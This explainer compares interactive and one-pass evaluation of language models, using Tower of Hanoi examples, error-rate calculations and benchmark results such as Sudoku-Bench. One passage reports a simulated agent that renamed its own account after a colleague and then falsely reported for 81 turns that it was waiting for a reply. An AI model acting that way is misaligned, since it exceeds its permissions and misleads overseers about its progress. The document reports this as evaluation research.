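# Interactive step-by-step evaluation of language models compared with one-pass scoring

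## How interactive evaluation differs from one-pass scoring

One-pass scoring and interactive evaluation are two common ways to test whether a language model can solve a problem that takes many steps. In one-pass scoring, the model writes its complete solution in a single response, which a grader then checks. The model may reason at length before it answers, but it receives no outside information while it does so. In interactive evaluation, the model answers in stages. A program called the environment applies each answer to the problem and sends back the new position, usually with a note on any error, before the model answers again.

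One-pass scoring and interactive evaluation can use the same problems, but they place different demands on a model. To write out sixty moves of a puzzle in one response, a model has to plan the moves, track the position of every piece after each move, and write all sixty without an error. If it makes an error, it gets no feedback. In an interactive test, the model can read the current position instead of remembering it, and in many such tests it can correct mistakes. It also has to use the feedback it receives, which one-pass scoring does not require. A model that is strong in one of these abilities and weak in another may therefore rank high under one procedure and low under the other.

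Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) offer a practical criterion in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*: a test is interactive if the model's actions influence later states, observations or rewards beyond a single test item. Length alone is not enough. An exam of a hundred questions is not interactive, because question 10 is the same whatever the model wrote for question 9, and neither is a very long response in which the model checks its own work.

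### Origins and present use

Interactive environments are older than the current generation of models. Researchers first used TextWorld, a 2018 generator of text-adventure games, to train agents by trial and error. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines it with four other game collections to test language models. MINT (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early interactive benchmark for ordinary exam-style problems, assembled from eight existing datasets of reasoning, programming and household tasks. In each turn, the model could write its reasoning and then either run Python code and read the result or propose a solution. It could propose two solutions and had a limit of between one and five turns. After a wrong first proposal, a simulated user replied, "Your answer is wrong." In a setting with more help, OpenAI's GPT-4 acted as a teacher and wrote advice.

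MINT gave an early sign that interactive and one-pass evaluation can rank models differently. Without advice from GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-2 solved 26.4% of the problems in one turn and its Claude-instant-1 solved 12.1%. With up to five turns, Claude-2 solved 39.9% and Claude-instant-1 solved 45.9%. However, each extra turn in MINT also gives the model another chance to run code, so the reversal doesn't separate skill with a tool from skill at repairing a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues also kept only problems that seemed to need interaction, and dropped those that GPT-3.5 finished within two turns. They also had to limit the number of model calls, since one of the eight datasets alone has 7,405 test questions, which would take about 37,000 calls at five turns each. The final benchmark has 586 of the initial 29,307 problems.

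The question matters more now that models are so often used as agents, which act over many steps in a browser, a code repository or another environment. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a loop of proposal, feedback and revision as the dominant pattern of agent use today. They measured success within K successive attempts, with feedback after each failure, and found that the model with the best first answer is often not the best at using feedback. One-pass scores can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a model for agent work.

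### The Tower of Hanoi

Much of the argument about the two procedures concerns one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs, A, B and C, and a set of disks of different sizes, which start stacked on peg A with the largest at the bottom and the smallest at the top. By convention, disk 1 is the smallest. The goal is to move the whole stack to peg C. A player may move only one disk at a time, must take it from the top of a peg, and may never put it on a smaller disk.

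The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves. Before the largest disk can move to C, the n − 1 smaller disks must all be on B. The largest disk then moves once, and moving the smaller disks from B to C takes as many moves as getting them to B did. Each additional disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so one to five disks take 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 moves, and ten disks take 1,023. Researchers can make the task as long as they like without changing its rules, and a short program can check any solution.

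Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, use the puzzle for strict one-pass scoring. Their validator goes through the model's list of moves in order, checking that each disk to be moved is on top of its peg and that the target peg is empty or has a larger disk on top. It accepts the answer only if every move is legal and the last one leaves all the disks on C. An answer can pass even if it uses more moves than necessary.

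### The interactive loop

An interactive version of the same puzzle begins with a prompt that contains the rules, the goal and the starting position. The model answers with a move, for example disk 1 from A to C. The environment checks whether the move is legal, and if it is, computes the new position and returns it with any feedback. This repeats until all the disks are on C, the model gives up, or the protocol ends the run.

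Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) used this kind of interactive loop in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. At each step, the model could move the top disk from one peg to another or end the game. The environment blocked illegal moves and returned the new state after every command. The model also received the full record of its earlier moves at each step.

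A step is one unit of the task, such as a single move. A turn is one exchange between the model and the environment, and it may contain one or more steps. In Su and colleagues' loop, each turn contains one step, which is common but not required.

### The choices that make one protocol unlike another

Interactive tests can have little in common beyond being interactive. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much differences in protocol affect scores. They ran three models that accept images as well as text on 15 mazes, for 45 runs per condition, and changed one feature of the protocol at a time. The models solved 27 of the 45 under the baseline, 11 when they had to give the entire sequence of actions in one turn, and 5 when they got the current state only as a picture, without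 its description in words. Guruprasad and colleagues warn that their absolute scores depend on the protocol. Although 45 runs per condition is a small number, a fall from 27 to 5 is hard to attribute to chance.

Perhaps the most important choice is whether the model or the environment tracks the state. In one-pass scoring, the model has to work out the position after each of its own moves. When the environment computes and shows the updated state, the model only has to choose the next move. Su and colleagues moved the Tower of Hanoi into an environment because it is hard to tell whether a model that fails in one pass planned badly or lost track of the disks. If the environment shows the state as a picture without words, the model also has to interpret the picture.

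Some protocols also spare the model from working out which moves are legal. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3-by-3 grid. In one condition, the environment updated the board and listed every legal move, so the model only had to pick one. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) describes a similar setup for a model that chooses among legal actions and never plans in text. Even with a list of legal moves, a model still has to find the ones that lead to a solution. The Tower of Hanoi has two legal moves when all the disks are on one peg and three otherwise, but a player choosing at random would have only a 1 in 1,458 chance of finding the seven-move solution for three disks.

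The more steps a model must give in each turn, the further ahead it must commit itself. In the sweep by Guruprasad and colleagues, the number of solves fell from 27 with one action per turn to 20 with several and 11 with all of them, as one would expect if a model tracks the maze less reliably the longer it goes without seeing it. However, Su and colleagues point out that a model may have memorized complete Tower of Hanoi solutions from its training data. Short turns may be harder for such a model, because a move-by-move format interrupts a solution that it could recite in one long response. Another condition of Schepanowski and Ling falls between the two formats. The model wrote a whole solution and, after a failure, wrote another from the last valid position, with up to three retries.

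Environments vary in how much error feedback they give after a mistake, from almost none to something close to a hint. ALFWorld, a household simulator among the games that Cui and colleagues use, has only one error message, "Nothing happens", for both unintelligible commands and commands that are impossible at that moment. The other games in the collection distinguish the two cases. Schepanowski and Ling compared three levels of feedback on their retries: none, a statement of what went wrong (including the tile involved), and the same statement plus the length of the shortest remaining solution. A model given a bare message has to find its own mistake. More precise feedback supplies the diagnosis and tests whether the model can act on it, and the length of the shortest solution also helps a little with planning. In *AsgardBench* (2026), a test of planning from images, some models did as well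 from text with detailed feedback as from images with a report of success or failure. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), the model has a command for checking the board, so it must also decide when to use it. Yen and colleagues hold that a score under sequential feedback has no definite meaning unless the kind of feedback is stated.

An interactive evaluation also has an error rule, which determines what happens to the run after a mistake. The environment may end the run, block the move, return to an earlier state, or carry on. The rule is severe in *Talking with Oompa Loompas* (2025), where a model has to learn an invented language by conversing in it. An invalid reply draws a fixed sentence of confusion, resets the conversation and ends the attempt. Simon Says, a game in which Cui and colleagues have the model repeat a list of commands, starts again from the beginning after any wrong action.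 Tests with rules like these measure reliability and leave little or no room for recovery, which means repairing an error and returning to a path that can still succeed. Blocking an illegal move makes recovery possible, but it also protects the model from the consequences of that move.

The task itself can limit recovery from a mistake, whatever rule the evaluation uses for errors. A legal but foolish move in the Tower of Hanoi only wastes time, since the player can always undo it. In ListWorld, a game in which the model deletes items from a list, a wrong deletion is final. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) introduced ListWorld as one of three games designed to find out which abilities hold models back. It supplies one ability from outside, for example by giving the model a correct next subtask or an exact account of the current state, and measures how much the success rate improves.

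How much history the model sees is a separate choice from whether it is given the current state. In the Tower of Hanoi, the current position contains everything needed to choose the best next move, so in principle the model does not need the history. Rakhsha and colleagues include a condition that supplies the state and removes the history. Without the history, however, a model cannot detect that it has returned to an earlier position. A long history creates two difficulties, since the model has to pick out what is relevant and the record includes its own mistakes. *CypherTurn* (2026), a benchmark in which models turn a conversation into database queries, separates these two difficulties with two protocols. The first supplies a correct history of all earlier turns, and the second keeps the history the model produced, including its errors.

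Finally, a protocol needs a limit on the number of actions, and these limits vary widely. Schepanowski and Ling allowed 50 moves per puzzle in their move-by-move condition, although no 8-puzzle needs more than 31. Guruprasad and colleagues allowed three times the length of the shortest solution in their main evaluation, but also ended a run after 30 consecutive steps without any change. That second rule ended 139 of their 150 runs, so the step limit rarely mattered. Cui and colleagues stopped every game at 100 steps, although in their hardest collection only 57% of the total score can be reached by then. *CypherTurn* allows three actions per turn in its first protocol and one shared pool for the whole session in its second, so the model must also decide how to divide the actions among turns. A tight limit tests efficiency, because with a looser one a model can take many unnecessary steps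 and still succeed. *Failing to Explore* (2026) varies the limit to measure how much models gain from a larger one.

### One run under three protocols

A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three disks shows how these choices affect a score. The disks start on peg A and have to reach peg C. The shortest solution is disk 1 to C, disk 2 to B, disk 1 to B, disk 3 to C, disk 1 to A, disk 2 to C, disk 1 to C. Suppose a model gets the first four moves right, which leaves peg A empty, disk 3 on C, and disk 2 on B with disk 1 on top. It then skips the fifth move and tries to move disk 2 to C while disk 1 is still on it.

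In one-pass scoring, the model writes its full answer before any move is checked. Here the answer has six moves: the four correct ones, disk 2 from B to C, and disk 1 from A to C. A strict validator rejects the answer at the fifth move and gives the model zero, the same score it would get for an error on the first move. A more lenient grader could skip the illegal move, but the next move would also fail because disk 1 is on B, not A, so one forgotten move would lead to two errors.

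Like one-pass scoring, an interactive protocol that stops at the first error records the run as a failure. But it can also show how far the model got, for example that it completed four steps before the error. This distinguishes the run from one that failed at the first step.

Under the third protocol, the environment rejects the move, leaves the disks where they are, and returns a message that disk 2 cannot move because disk 1 is on top of it. The model then moves disk 1 to A, disk 2 to C, and disk 1 to C, which solves the puzzle. It took eight attempts to make seven moves, so the same run would have failed under a limit of seven one-move turns.

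| Protocol | Moves attempted | Reaches the goal | Steps before the first error | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass scoring | 6 | No | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Interactive, stops at the first error | 5 | No | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Interactive, blocks, explains and allows a retry | 8 | Yes | 4 | 7 of 8 |

The number of steps before the first error is the same in all three rows, because any recovery comes after that error. Step accuracy, the share of steps that are correct, does differ between the rows, but Rakhsha and colleagues found that it can exceed 60% in settings where the success rate, the share of runs that reach the goal, is almost zero. The success rate, in turn, doesn't distinguish a repaired run from a flawless one. Yang and colleagues call this outcome-based scoring and contrast it with process-based scoring, which can give two successful runs different scores depending on the steps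 they took.

The example assumes that the model makes the same mistake under both protocols, which a real comparison cannot guarantee. A model that had just received the position after the fourth move, with disk 1 on top of disk 2, might not have tried to move disk 2. Changing the protocol therefore affects both how often a model makes errors and how much each error lowers its score, and these two effects cannot be separated by comparing final scores alone.

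## What the number of steps before the first error measures

The number of steps before the first error is how many steps a language model completes correctly before its first wrong one. A short calculation, with the model's error rate held fixed while the error rule changes, gives this number a precise meaning and shows how much of a score comes from the rule.

### A constant error rate without repair

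Suppose a model gets each step right with the same probability p, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, and a single error ends the run. The task accuracy at length n, which is the share of runs that complete n steps without an error, is then p^n.

The mean number of steps before the first error also follows from p. A run begins with at least k correct steps with probability p^k. Adding these probabilities from k = 1 to n, the number of steps in the task, gives the mean, p + p^2 + ... + p^n, which equals p(1 − p^n)/(1 − p).

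Horizon length, H, is the task length at which task accuracy falls below a chosen level s. If p is the accuracy of each step, setting p^H equal to s gives H = ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up to a whole step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) present this formula as Proposition 1 of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They offer it as an illustration and state that it assumes step accuracy is independent and constant, and that the model never corrects itself.

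A Tower of Hanoi with seven disks takes 127 moves. If the probability p of getting each move right is 0.99, about 28% of runs finish without an error, and the mean number of steps before the first error is about 71. The 50% horizon, the number of steps at which half of runs are still free of errors, is 69. The mean and the horizon are close only by coincidence, because the mean depends on the length of the task and the horizon does not. On an endless task, the mean would be 99.

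When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The horizon is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 139 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, because a gain from 99% to 99.9% is hard to notice on a single step.

### What a retry changes

Suppose the environment blocks a wrong move and lets the model retry that step once. If errors on the two attempts are independent, a step fails only when both are wrong, with probability 0.01 × 0.01. Success per step rises to 0.9999, and about 99% of runs reach the goal. If half of the retries repeat the mistake and the rest succeed, success per step is only 0.995, and about 53% of runs reach the goal.

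| 127-step task | Model with p = 0.99 | Model with p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate if the first error ends the run | 28% | 88% |
| Success rate with one retry per step, half of which repeat the mistake | 53% | 94% |
| Success rate with one retry per step and independent errors | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Mean steps before the first error, under any of these rules | 71 | 119 |

The error rule can therefore matter more than the model. With independent retries, the weaker model in the table reaches the goal more often than a model that has a tenth of its error rate but no retries. As in the three-disk example, the number of steps before the first error does not change with the rule, and it does not measure recovery. Two models that both average 71 steps before the first error could reach the goal in 99% and 28% of runs under the same rule, if the first makes independent errors on its retries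 and the second always repeats its mistake.

Small differences between rules also matter. The weaker model succeeds in 63% of runs if it gets one retry for the whole run instead of one per step, and in 48% if it can only restart once, from the beginning, after its first error. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports that, with the same number of retries, agents that operate a computer also succeeded more often when they returned to a suitable earlier state than when they restarted the task. The gap narrowed as the number of retries grew.

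Real retries are probably far from independent. *SkillHorizon* (2026), a study of long agent tasks, measured how often models repaired a failed goal within the next three checks and within the next seven. In the 64K workload band, recovery rose only from 84.4% after three checks to 87.9% after seven. If every check had been an independent chance with the same odds, recovery would have reached nearly 99%. In the 1M band, recovery rose from 69.6% to 73.0%, where independence would have given about 94%. Models may have repeated their mistakes, or some errors may have been much harder to repair than others. Either way, extra retries help less than the simple formula implies.

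Retrying also requires a way to detect the error. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for robots, which have no program to confirm that they have picked up a cup, for example. If a checker judges each attempt correctly with probability α, it calls for a retry with probability r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α. The step then succeeds within k attempts with probability pα(1 − r^k)/(1 − r). With a perfect checker this becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 0.9999 for two attempts at p = 0.99. With a checker that is right 90% of the time, allowing two attempts per step completes only about 20% of 127-step runs, fewer than with no checker. Most of the loss comes from correct steps that the checker rejects twice. A Tower of Hanoi environment can always identify illegal moves, so it avoids this problem for those errors. Wang and colleagues add that retries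 can succeed more often than independent attempts would if the agent learns why the last attempt failed and changes its approach.

Some protocols let a run continue from the wrong state after an error, instead of blocking the error or ending the run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe this case with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. In their illustration, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% of runs survive. The mean number of steps before the first error is about 31 in both cases.

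### Uneven steps, finished runs and long turns

The steps in a real task are rarely equally difficult. Suppose a model gets each of 126 steps right with probability 0.999 but has only an even chance on one other step. It completes 44% of its runs wherever the hard step comes. The model averages 119 steps before its first error if the hard step is last, but only 62 if it is fifth. A model that is 99% accurate on every step averages 71, even though it completes fewer of its runs. When a hard step comes early, the number of steps before the first error can therefore fail to show how well a model would have done on later steps.

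One remedy is to give partial credit, as in *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), which divides each task into three to six subtasks and gives weighted credit for each one the agent completes. An agent that fails early can still earn credit for later subtasks that do not depend on the failed one. Unlike counting steps, this method requires someone to choose the subtasks and their weights.

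A model that completes all 127 steps without an error scores 127 only because the task ends there. In the example with p = 0.99, the runs that fail average 50 steps, and including the finished runs raises the mean to 71. The better the model, the more this limit lowers its score, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten raises the mean only from 71 to 119.

Statisticians call such runs right-censored, meaning that the first error would have come at some unknown later point. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), agents can end an episode by making a claim. The paper treats those that have made no claim by step 20 as censored and reports the mean number of steps up to that limit. The mean number of steps before the first error is the same kind of quantity, so it is only comparable between tests with the same maximum length. If the error rate is constant, dividing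 the number of first errors by the number of steps attempted avoids this problem. In the example, 0.72 first errors per run divided by 72 attempted steps per run gives the correct rate of 1%.

The number of steps per turn also affects the count. If a model gives ten moves per turn and the environment reports only whether the whole turn was correct, an error on the 61st move and one on the 68th both leave six correct turns. The number of steps per turn also changes how much retries help. With one independent retry per turn, the 99% model completes 89% of its runs when it gives ten moves at a time and 99% when it gives one. These figures assume that the error rate per step is the same in both cases. It may not be, since Sinha and colleagues found that no single number of steps per turn suited all models.

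### What counts as an error

The count also depends on what the evaluator means by an error: an illegal step, a suboptimal one, or one that makes the goal unreachable. In the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, the shortest solution takes seven moves and starts by moving the smallest disk to the target peg, C. Suppose a model moves that disk to peg B first, then to C, and plays perfectly from there, finishing in eight moves. If suboptimal moves are errors, the model scores zero because its first move was one. If only illegal moves are errors, it made none and gets the highest possible score. The result is the same if only moves that make the goal unreachable are errors, because every legal move in this puzzle can be reversed.

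If only illegal moves count as errors, a model can avoid errors without solving the puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that moves disk 1 back and forth between two pegs never makes an illegal move. Its step accuracy is 100% and its number of steps before the first error grows until the protocol stops the run, but its success rate is zero. Counting suboptimal moves as errors catches this at once, but it penalizes a harmless detour as heavily as a mistake that ends the run. It also requires the evaluator to know the best move in every position, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi but often impossible for ordinary tasks.

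Agents in realistic settings can get stuck in a similar way. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own account after that colleague, sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. They note that no single step in the run is a familiar kind of model error.

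Khanal and colleagues try to detect such breakdowns from the order in which an agent uses its tools. They measure how disordered the mix of tools is in windows of five calls, and flag a breakdown when the disorder suddenly rises. This suits an agent that switches aimlessly between tools, but it would miss the simplest kind of loop, in which an agent repeats a single call, because that produces no disorder. A direct check for states that the run has already visited would catch this loop.

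### The compounding-error argument

The formula p^n also underlies a well-known argument against language models in general. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made it in 2023 in posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. LeCun supposed that every token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls toward zero as n grows. LeCun argued that training can reduce e but cannot remove the problem, so solving it would require models that are not autoregressive. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports that LeCun was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025.

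The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about its assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman that independence is a strong assumption. Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself as it writes.

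Repair is the most important of the three for long tasks. Miranda proposes testing LeCun's formula against one in which a run can leave the correct path and return to it, with the help of a program that checks each step. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal version of the compounding argument, which needs the explicit assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption fits the final list of moves in strict one-pass scoring, where one illegal move makes the answer wrong, whatever follows, but it does not fit the reasoning before that list, where a model can notice a mistake and start again, or an interactive test that allows retries.

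Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, instead question whether every token matters equally. They cite work in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, and argue that most consequential errors occur at these key tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a fatal error, the whole text is correct about 0.004% of the time. If only 90 tokens carry that risk and the rest are safe, it is correct about 40% of the time. They also suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. This seems a poor fit for the Tower of Hanoi, because each additional move adds another chance of error. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

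Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, accept that errors compound and correct them at every step. Their system, MAKER, made no errors in solving a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes more than a million moves. It gives each move to a separate model call and samples answers until one leads every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are the same, the vote is right with probability p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k). At p = 0.99, a lead of four votes would complete 20 disks, or 1,048,575 moves, about 99% of the time. Voting fails if most samples contain the same mistake, so MAKER also discards answers with warning signs, such as a wrong format. The result shows that a small error rate per step need not prevent a system that can correct errors from completing a very long task, though it does not show that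 one model could write a million correct moves in one response.

### Whether the failure rate is constant

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea of a constant failure rate to AI agents. He used results on research-engineering tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task explained the agents' results well. Each agent would then have a half-life. If it succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, it should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

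Ord gave up this hypothesis in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports a new analysis of METR's data that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. It adds a parameter k, which is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and humans had about 0.37. If T is the 50% horizon, success on a task of length t is 0.5^((t/T)^k). An agent with a one-hour horizon and a k of 0.6 would succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant rate, but would do worse than a constant rate predicts on tasks shorter than an hour. It would reach 99% success only on tasks of about three seconds, instead of 52 seconds.

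These extremes are very uncertain. Ord notes that a third type of curve fits the data slightly better and predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the new analysis does. The falling rate also does not prove that agents become more reliable as they work, since it comes from comparing tasks of different lengths and not from timing failures within runs. Suppose that the model gets each step right with probability 0.999 in half of all runs and 0.98 in the other half. The error rate among runs that have not yet failed starts at 1.05% and falls to 0.34% after 100 steps, because the less accurate runs tend to fail first. About 48% of runs complete all 127 steps, although the average step accuracy of 98.95% would predict only 26%.

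Success rates on longer workflows also differ from the simple product, though not always in the same direction. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on single software tasks and on chains of up to 20 tasks. Multiplying the single-task success rates predicted that models would complete 41.4% of the longest chains, but they completed 74.4%. Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons. A model that handles the early tasks in a chain tends to handle the later ones too, much as in the example above. The chain grader also skips some intermediate checks, so part of the gap comes from easier scoring.

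Khanal and colleagues found the opposite. The success of the model Qwen3 30B fell to 22.2%, where a constant rate predicted 33.0%. They suggest that errors tend to occur together, but this alone should make flawless runs more common than the average step accuracy implies. More likely, their longer tasks also contain harder steps. For example, a short task might be to fix one function, and a long one to add a login system across many parts of a program.

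Ord's failure rate can fall even when errors lead to more errors, because it covers only agents that have not yet failed. Sinha and colleagues found that models can become less accurate after seeing their own mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues point to a similar pattern in SWE-agent, a coding agent. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Difficult code could explain some of that drop, since it makes both the first edit and the next one more likely to fail.

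### What the other metrics leave out

Step accuracy counts every step, including those after an error, but it does not show how the errors are distributed. For example, 100 runs of 127 steps with 127 errors in total have a step accuracy of 99%. Task accuracy is zero if every run contains at least one of those errors, but 99% if they are all in one run. Step accuracy also depends on how the grader treats the consequences of a mistake. Sinha and colleagues have the model keep a running sum, and they grade each change to it separately, so a wrong total does not make every later step wrong.

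Task accuracy is a strict measure of reliability, useful where even one error is unacceptable. Like strict one-pass scoring, it does not distinguish an early failure from a late one, and it gives no credit for correcting an error. The success rate does credit corrections, but it depends on the number of retries and the quality of the feedback as well as the model's skill. It can also count nearly complete work as a failure. Wan and colleagues examined failed 20-task chains, excluding those from two problematic groups, and found that in 77% of them the agent had put the system into the correct final state and failed only on its final answer.

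An average success rate also does not show whether a model always solves some tasks or sometimes solves all of them. Wan and colleagues ran each task five times. The best and worst models differed by seven percentage points in the share of tasks they solved at least once, but by 44 points in the share they solved all five times.

A horizon expresses reliability as a length, which is easier to picture than a probability, but it reduces a curve to one point. Two models with the same 50% horizon can have very different 99% horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the horizon as the time a human expert would need for the task, and estimates it from a curve fitted to successes and failures. An agent may make and repair many mistakes before it succeeds, so a horizon in hours cannot be converted into a number of error-free steps.

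## Benchmarks that score the same puzzles both ways

The calculations above show that the error rule can change a score more than the model does. Two puzzle benchmarks offer a check on real models, since both test the same models in one pass and interactively. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku et al., 2025) reports little overall difference between the two procedures, and several models did worse interactively. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (March 2026), however, interaction nearly tripled the strongest model's success rate.

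### Sudoku-Bench: an updated board but no corrections

A Sudoku is a square grid that the solver fills so that each row, column and marked region contains every digit once. *Sudoku-Bench* has 100 puzzles, of which 15 are 4×4, 15 are 6×6 and 70 are the usual 9×9. Twenty of the 100 are ordinary Sudokus, made by hand at the Japanese puzzle publisher Nikoli. The other 80 add rules, such as requiring digits to increase along a line, and many start with an empty grid. Each puzzle has exactly one solution. The model gets the rules and the position of every line and symbol as text, and it cannot run code.

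In the interactive mode, the model gives at least one digit per turn and the environment returns the updated board. The model cannot take a digit back, and the first wrong digit ends the run. To keep the context short, the environment retains only the original instructions and the model's last five responses. Seely and colleagues ran each model once on each puzzle in each mode. The full set has 100 puzzles, so one percentage point equals one puzzle.

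| Model | One-pass, all puzzles | Interactive, all puzzles | One-pass, 4×4 only | Interactive, 4×4 only | Mean correct digits, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 14% | – | 73.3% | 60.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 11% | 60.0% | 73.3% | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B A22B | 8% | 6% | 53.3% | 40.0% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 30B A3B | 7% | 1% | 46.7% | 6.7% | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6% | 9% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 2.3 |
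| Grok 3 Mini | 6% | 8% | 40.0% | 53.3% | 2.0 |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 6% | 4% | 40.0% | 26.7% | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6% | 4% | 40.0% | 26.7% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 5% | – | 33.3% | 40.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 2% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0.6 |

Three more models solved nothing in either mode. The dashes mark interactive runs that Seely and colleagues left incomplete on the large grids because of cost, so the best one-pass model has no overall interactive score.

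The two modes rank the models differently. Qwen 3 30B A3B solved 7 puzzles in one pass and DeepSeek R1 solved 6, but in interactive evaluation DeepSeek R1 solved 9 and the Qwen model solved 1, which placed it below GPT-4.1. These differences rest on very few puzzles. Every interactive solve was a 4×4 grid, and the one-pass solves across all the models included only three 6×6 grids and two 9×9 grids. DeepSeek R1 gained only three small grids, with one run each. Even if it kept all six of its one-pass solves and added three, a change that one-sided would occur by chance a quarter of the time. For Qwen 3 30B A3B, which had the largest change of the eleven models with complete scores, the corresponding probability is at least 3%.

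Seely and colleagues conclude that feedback slightly improved results on the smaller puzzles, but their table hardly supports this. On the 4×4 grids, the ten models listed above solved 60 of 150 puzzles interactively and 66 of 150 in one pass. Four models did better interactively, five did worse and one did the same. The five that did worse included all four Qwen models, a pattern that looks less like chance than any single model's change.

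It is odd that any model scores lower in the interactive mode, which sets no upper limit on digits per turn. A model could write its entire one-pass answer in the first turn and do just as well. The lower scores must come from luck or from what models do when the prompt invites a partial answer.

Transcripts from Sakana AI, the Japanese company that released the benchmark, suggest one possible cause. In the first six runs of one set in Sakana AI's *Sudoku Benchmark Run Details*, only one run ended on a wrong digit. Four ended because the model gave no valid digit, and one because it filled a cell that already held a digit. In one of the four, the model responded that it did not know the outlines of the regions. The prompt had left them out, although the puzzle was meant to use standard boxes of two rows by three columns. In another, the model responded with a request for the numbers inside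 the circles, which the solver is supposed to work out. In a second set, five runs on the same six puzzles ended on a wrong digit, and the sixth solved a 4×4 grid in six turns. In the first set, the only answer recorded for that grid is empty.

Because an invalid answer ends the run, the score partly depends on whether the model keeps to the format. Each additional turn is another chance to break the format, so a model prone to such errors would lose more in the interactive mode. Format errors could explain some of the Qwen models' losses. Some runs also end on a format error rather than a wrong digit, so the mean number of correct digits does not exactly measure how many steps a model completes before its first wrong digit.

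The average number of correct digits still shows where runs fail. On the 4×4 grids, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed about 174 correct digits in 15 runs. The 11 grids it solved would need 176 digits if they all started empty, so its four failed runs probably contributed almost none. DeepSeek R1 placed about 143, and its nine solved grids would need 144. If the models had the same success rates but a constant error rate per digit, Gemini would have averaged 13.6 correct digits instead of 11.6, and DeepSeek 12.3 instead of 9.5. Most runs seem to have either failed almost immediately or succeeded. On the 6×6 grids, no model averaged more than 1.1 correct digits.

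This fits Seely and colleagues' explanation for the small difference between the modes. Many variants require a "break-in", a chain of deductions a solver must complete before placing any digit. In a puzzle named *Ascension*, the grid starts empty and the first digit depends on three separate observations about how the rules interact. An expert needed about four and a half minutes for the break-in and 35 for the whole puzzle, and none of the tested models made progress. An updated board doesn't help a model find the first digit. It adds little later either, because a digit in a Sudoku never moves, so a model can recover the position from its own list of answers. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, every move changes which moves are possible next.

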